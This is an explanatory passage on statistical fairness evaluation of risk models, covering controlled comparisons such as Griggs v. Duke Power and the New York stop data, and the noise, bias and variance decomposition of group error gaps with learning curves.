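Adjustment can also hide what the evaluator is looking for. Jung and colleagues discuss *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees. The court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and ruled the requirement illegal.

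Suppose 80% of a firm's white employees and 40% of its Black employees have diplomas, and the firm promotes half of the diploma holders in each group and nobody else. It therefore promotes 40% of white employees and 20% of Black employees, a gap of 20 percentage points. Controlling for the diploma makes the gap disappear, because the firm promotes diploma holders at the same rate in both groups. But if the diploma is irrelevant to the job, that gap is the harm the law forbids.

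Economists call this distortion "included-variable bias". Controlling for too little can also mislead. If lenders rely on payment history and the data omit it, a gap may look like discrimination when it is not. Jung and colleagues propose controlling only for estimated risk. They use all the recorded features to predict the outcome that the decision is meant to depend on, then compare how often people from different groups with the same predicted risk receive each decision. With this method, a diploma counts only as far as it predicts performance. They also calculate how much an unrecorded factor could change the result.

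They applied this method to 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon. These gaps were substantially larger than those from a standard regression that controlled for every recorded feature, so the standard regression had understated the disparity. The method still depends on good estimates of risk, and police find weapons only on the people they search, another case of selective labels.

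The same objection applies to the Californian income data. The features include education and occupation, and discrimination can affect both, so a gap they explain may still be unfair. An evaluator should control for them when testing whether the model treats similar people alike, but not when measuring how its errors fall on each group.

*Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*, a 2025 audit, combines statistics with medical judgement. When a model performed differently for two groups, the researchers took the ten risk factors whose frequency differed most between the groups. For each factor, they compared the groups again, separately among people with the factor and people without it. If the gap shrank and lost its statistical significance in both subsets, the factor was a possible explanation. They did not accept the factor as a justification for the gap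 if it was irrelevant to lung cancer or differed between the groups only because of how the study had recruited its patients. However, dividing the data also reduces the power of the tests, so a gap can lose its significance even if the factor is unrelated to the gap.

*Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) argues against comparing error rates only after controlling completely for base rates, because this can permit huge disparities. It proposes weighing the size of an error-rate gap against the difference in base rates that might justify it. Under this approach, a difference in base rates doesn't automatically excuse the whole gap, but someone still has to decide how large a gap it can justify.

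### Poor fit, too little data or noise

Controlled evaluation cannot show whether a gap comes from a poor model or is unavoidable, but another analysis sometimes can. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), Chen, Johansson and Sontag imagine training a model many times on different samples of people and divide each group's average error into three parts.

- Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available features.
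- Bias is the error that arises when the scores, averaged over all the training samples, miss the true risk. This is statistical bias in the score as an estimate of a person's risk.
- Variance is the error that arises because the scores change from one training sample to another.

The calculation is simplest for the squared difference between score and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for people in the positive class and 0 for everyone else. If someone's true risk is r, the noise term is r(1 − r), the bias term is the squared difference between their average score and r, and the variance term is the variance of their scores. Suppose everyone in Group A has a risk of 0.2, and their scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Everyone in Group B has a risk of 0.3, but their scores average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2.

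| | Group A | Group B | Difference | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.05 | Record more informative features |
| Bias | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Use a more flexible model |
| Variance | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | Train on more people from Group B |
| Total error | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.09 | |

The TPR and FPR can be split into parts in a similar way, but the parts need extra weights because random changes in a model reduce its errors on people it usually misclassifies.

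If the noise differs between two groups, no model can equalise their errors unless it gets new information or deliberately adds bias or variance. Chen, Johansson and Sontag therefore advise developers to try collecting more data before sacrificing accuracy to close a gap. (*FairTree* also separates bias from variance, but it compares the average and the spread of a single model's errors in each group, so its results do not point to the same remedies.)

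A learning curve shows how much each group's error would fall with more training data. The developer trains the model on samples of increasing size n and fits the curve αn^(−β) + δ to each group's error. The first term shrinks as n grows, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

On the Adult income data, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40%. According to the fitted curves, unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 points in the false negative rate and 8 points in the false positive rate. The false positive rates measured with the full dataset, 11.1% for men and 3.3% for women, were already about 8 points apart, so more data of the same kind would hardly change that gap. One estimate of the noise was also higher for men (10% to 19%) than for women (4% to 7%).

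The researchers then looked for places where better features might help. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-income women and 16% of high-income men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of high-income women and 46% of high-income men. The researchers suggested dividing managerial jobs into finer categories, since the existing features may predict men's salaries in these jobs better than women's.

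Two other datasets led to different advice. A model that predicted ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews had a squared error of 0.36 for books by women and 0.22 for books by men. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women. When the researchers trained on more equal numbers, the error for women's books fell far below the error for men's, which points to a shortage of training data. In the records of 25,879 intensive-care patients, the error in predicting deaths among cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. The learning curves suggested that data from more patients would not help, so the researchers recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories.

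Variance is fairly easy to estimate by resampling the training data. Bias and noise are much harder to separate, because nobody observes the best possible model. A simulation in the paper's supplement shows that estimating the remaining error from a learning curve is difficult even when the data follow one. Remedies for noise and bias are therefore informed guesses until someone tries them.

A difference in noise can also have more than one explanation. In the original hospital example, the average noise is 0.12 in Group X, 0.17 in Group Y and 0.19 in Group Z. X and Y differ because Y has more patients with the warning sign, for whom the outcome is harder to predict. Y and Z have identical patients, and differ only because Z's clinic does not record the sign. The hospital cannot tell from the noise estimates which explanation is right, but it could find out by recording the sign for a sample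 of patients in Z.
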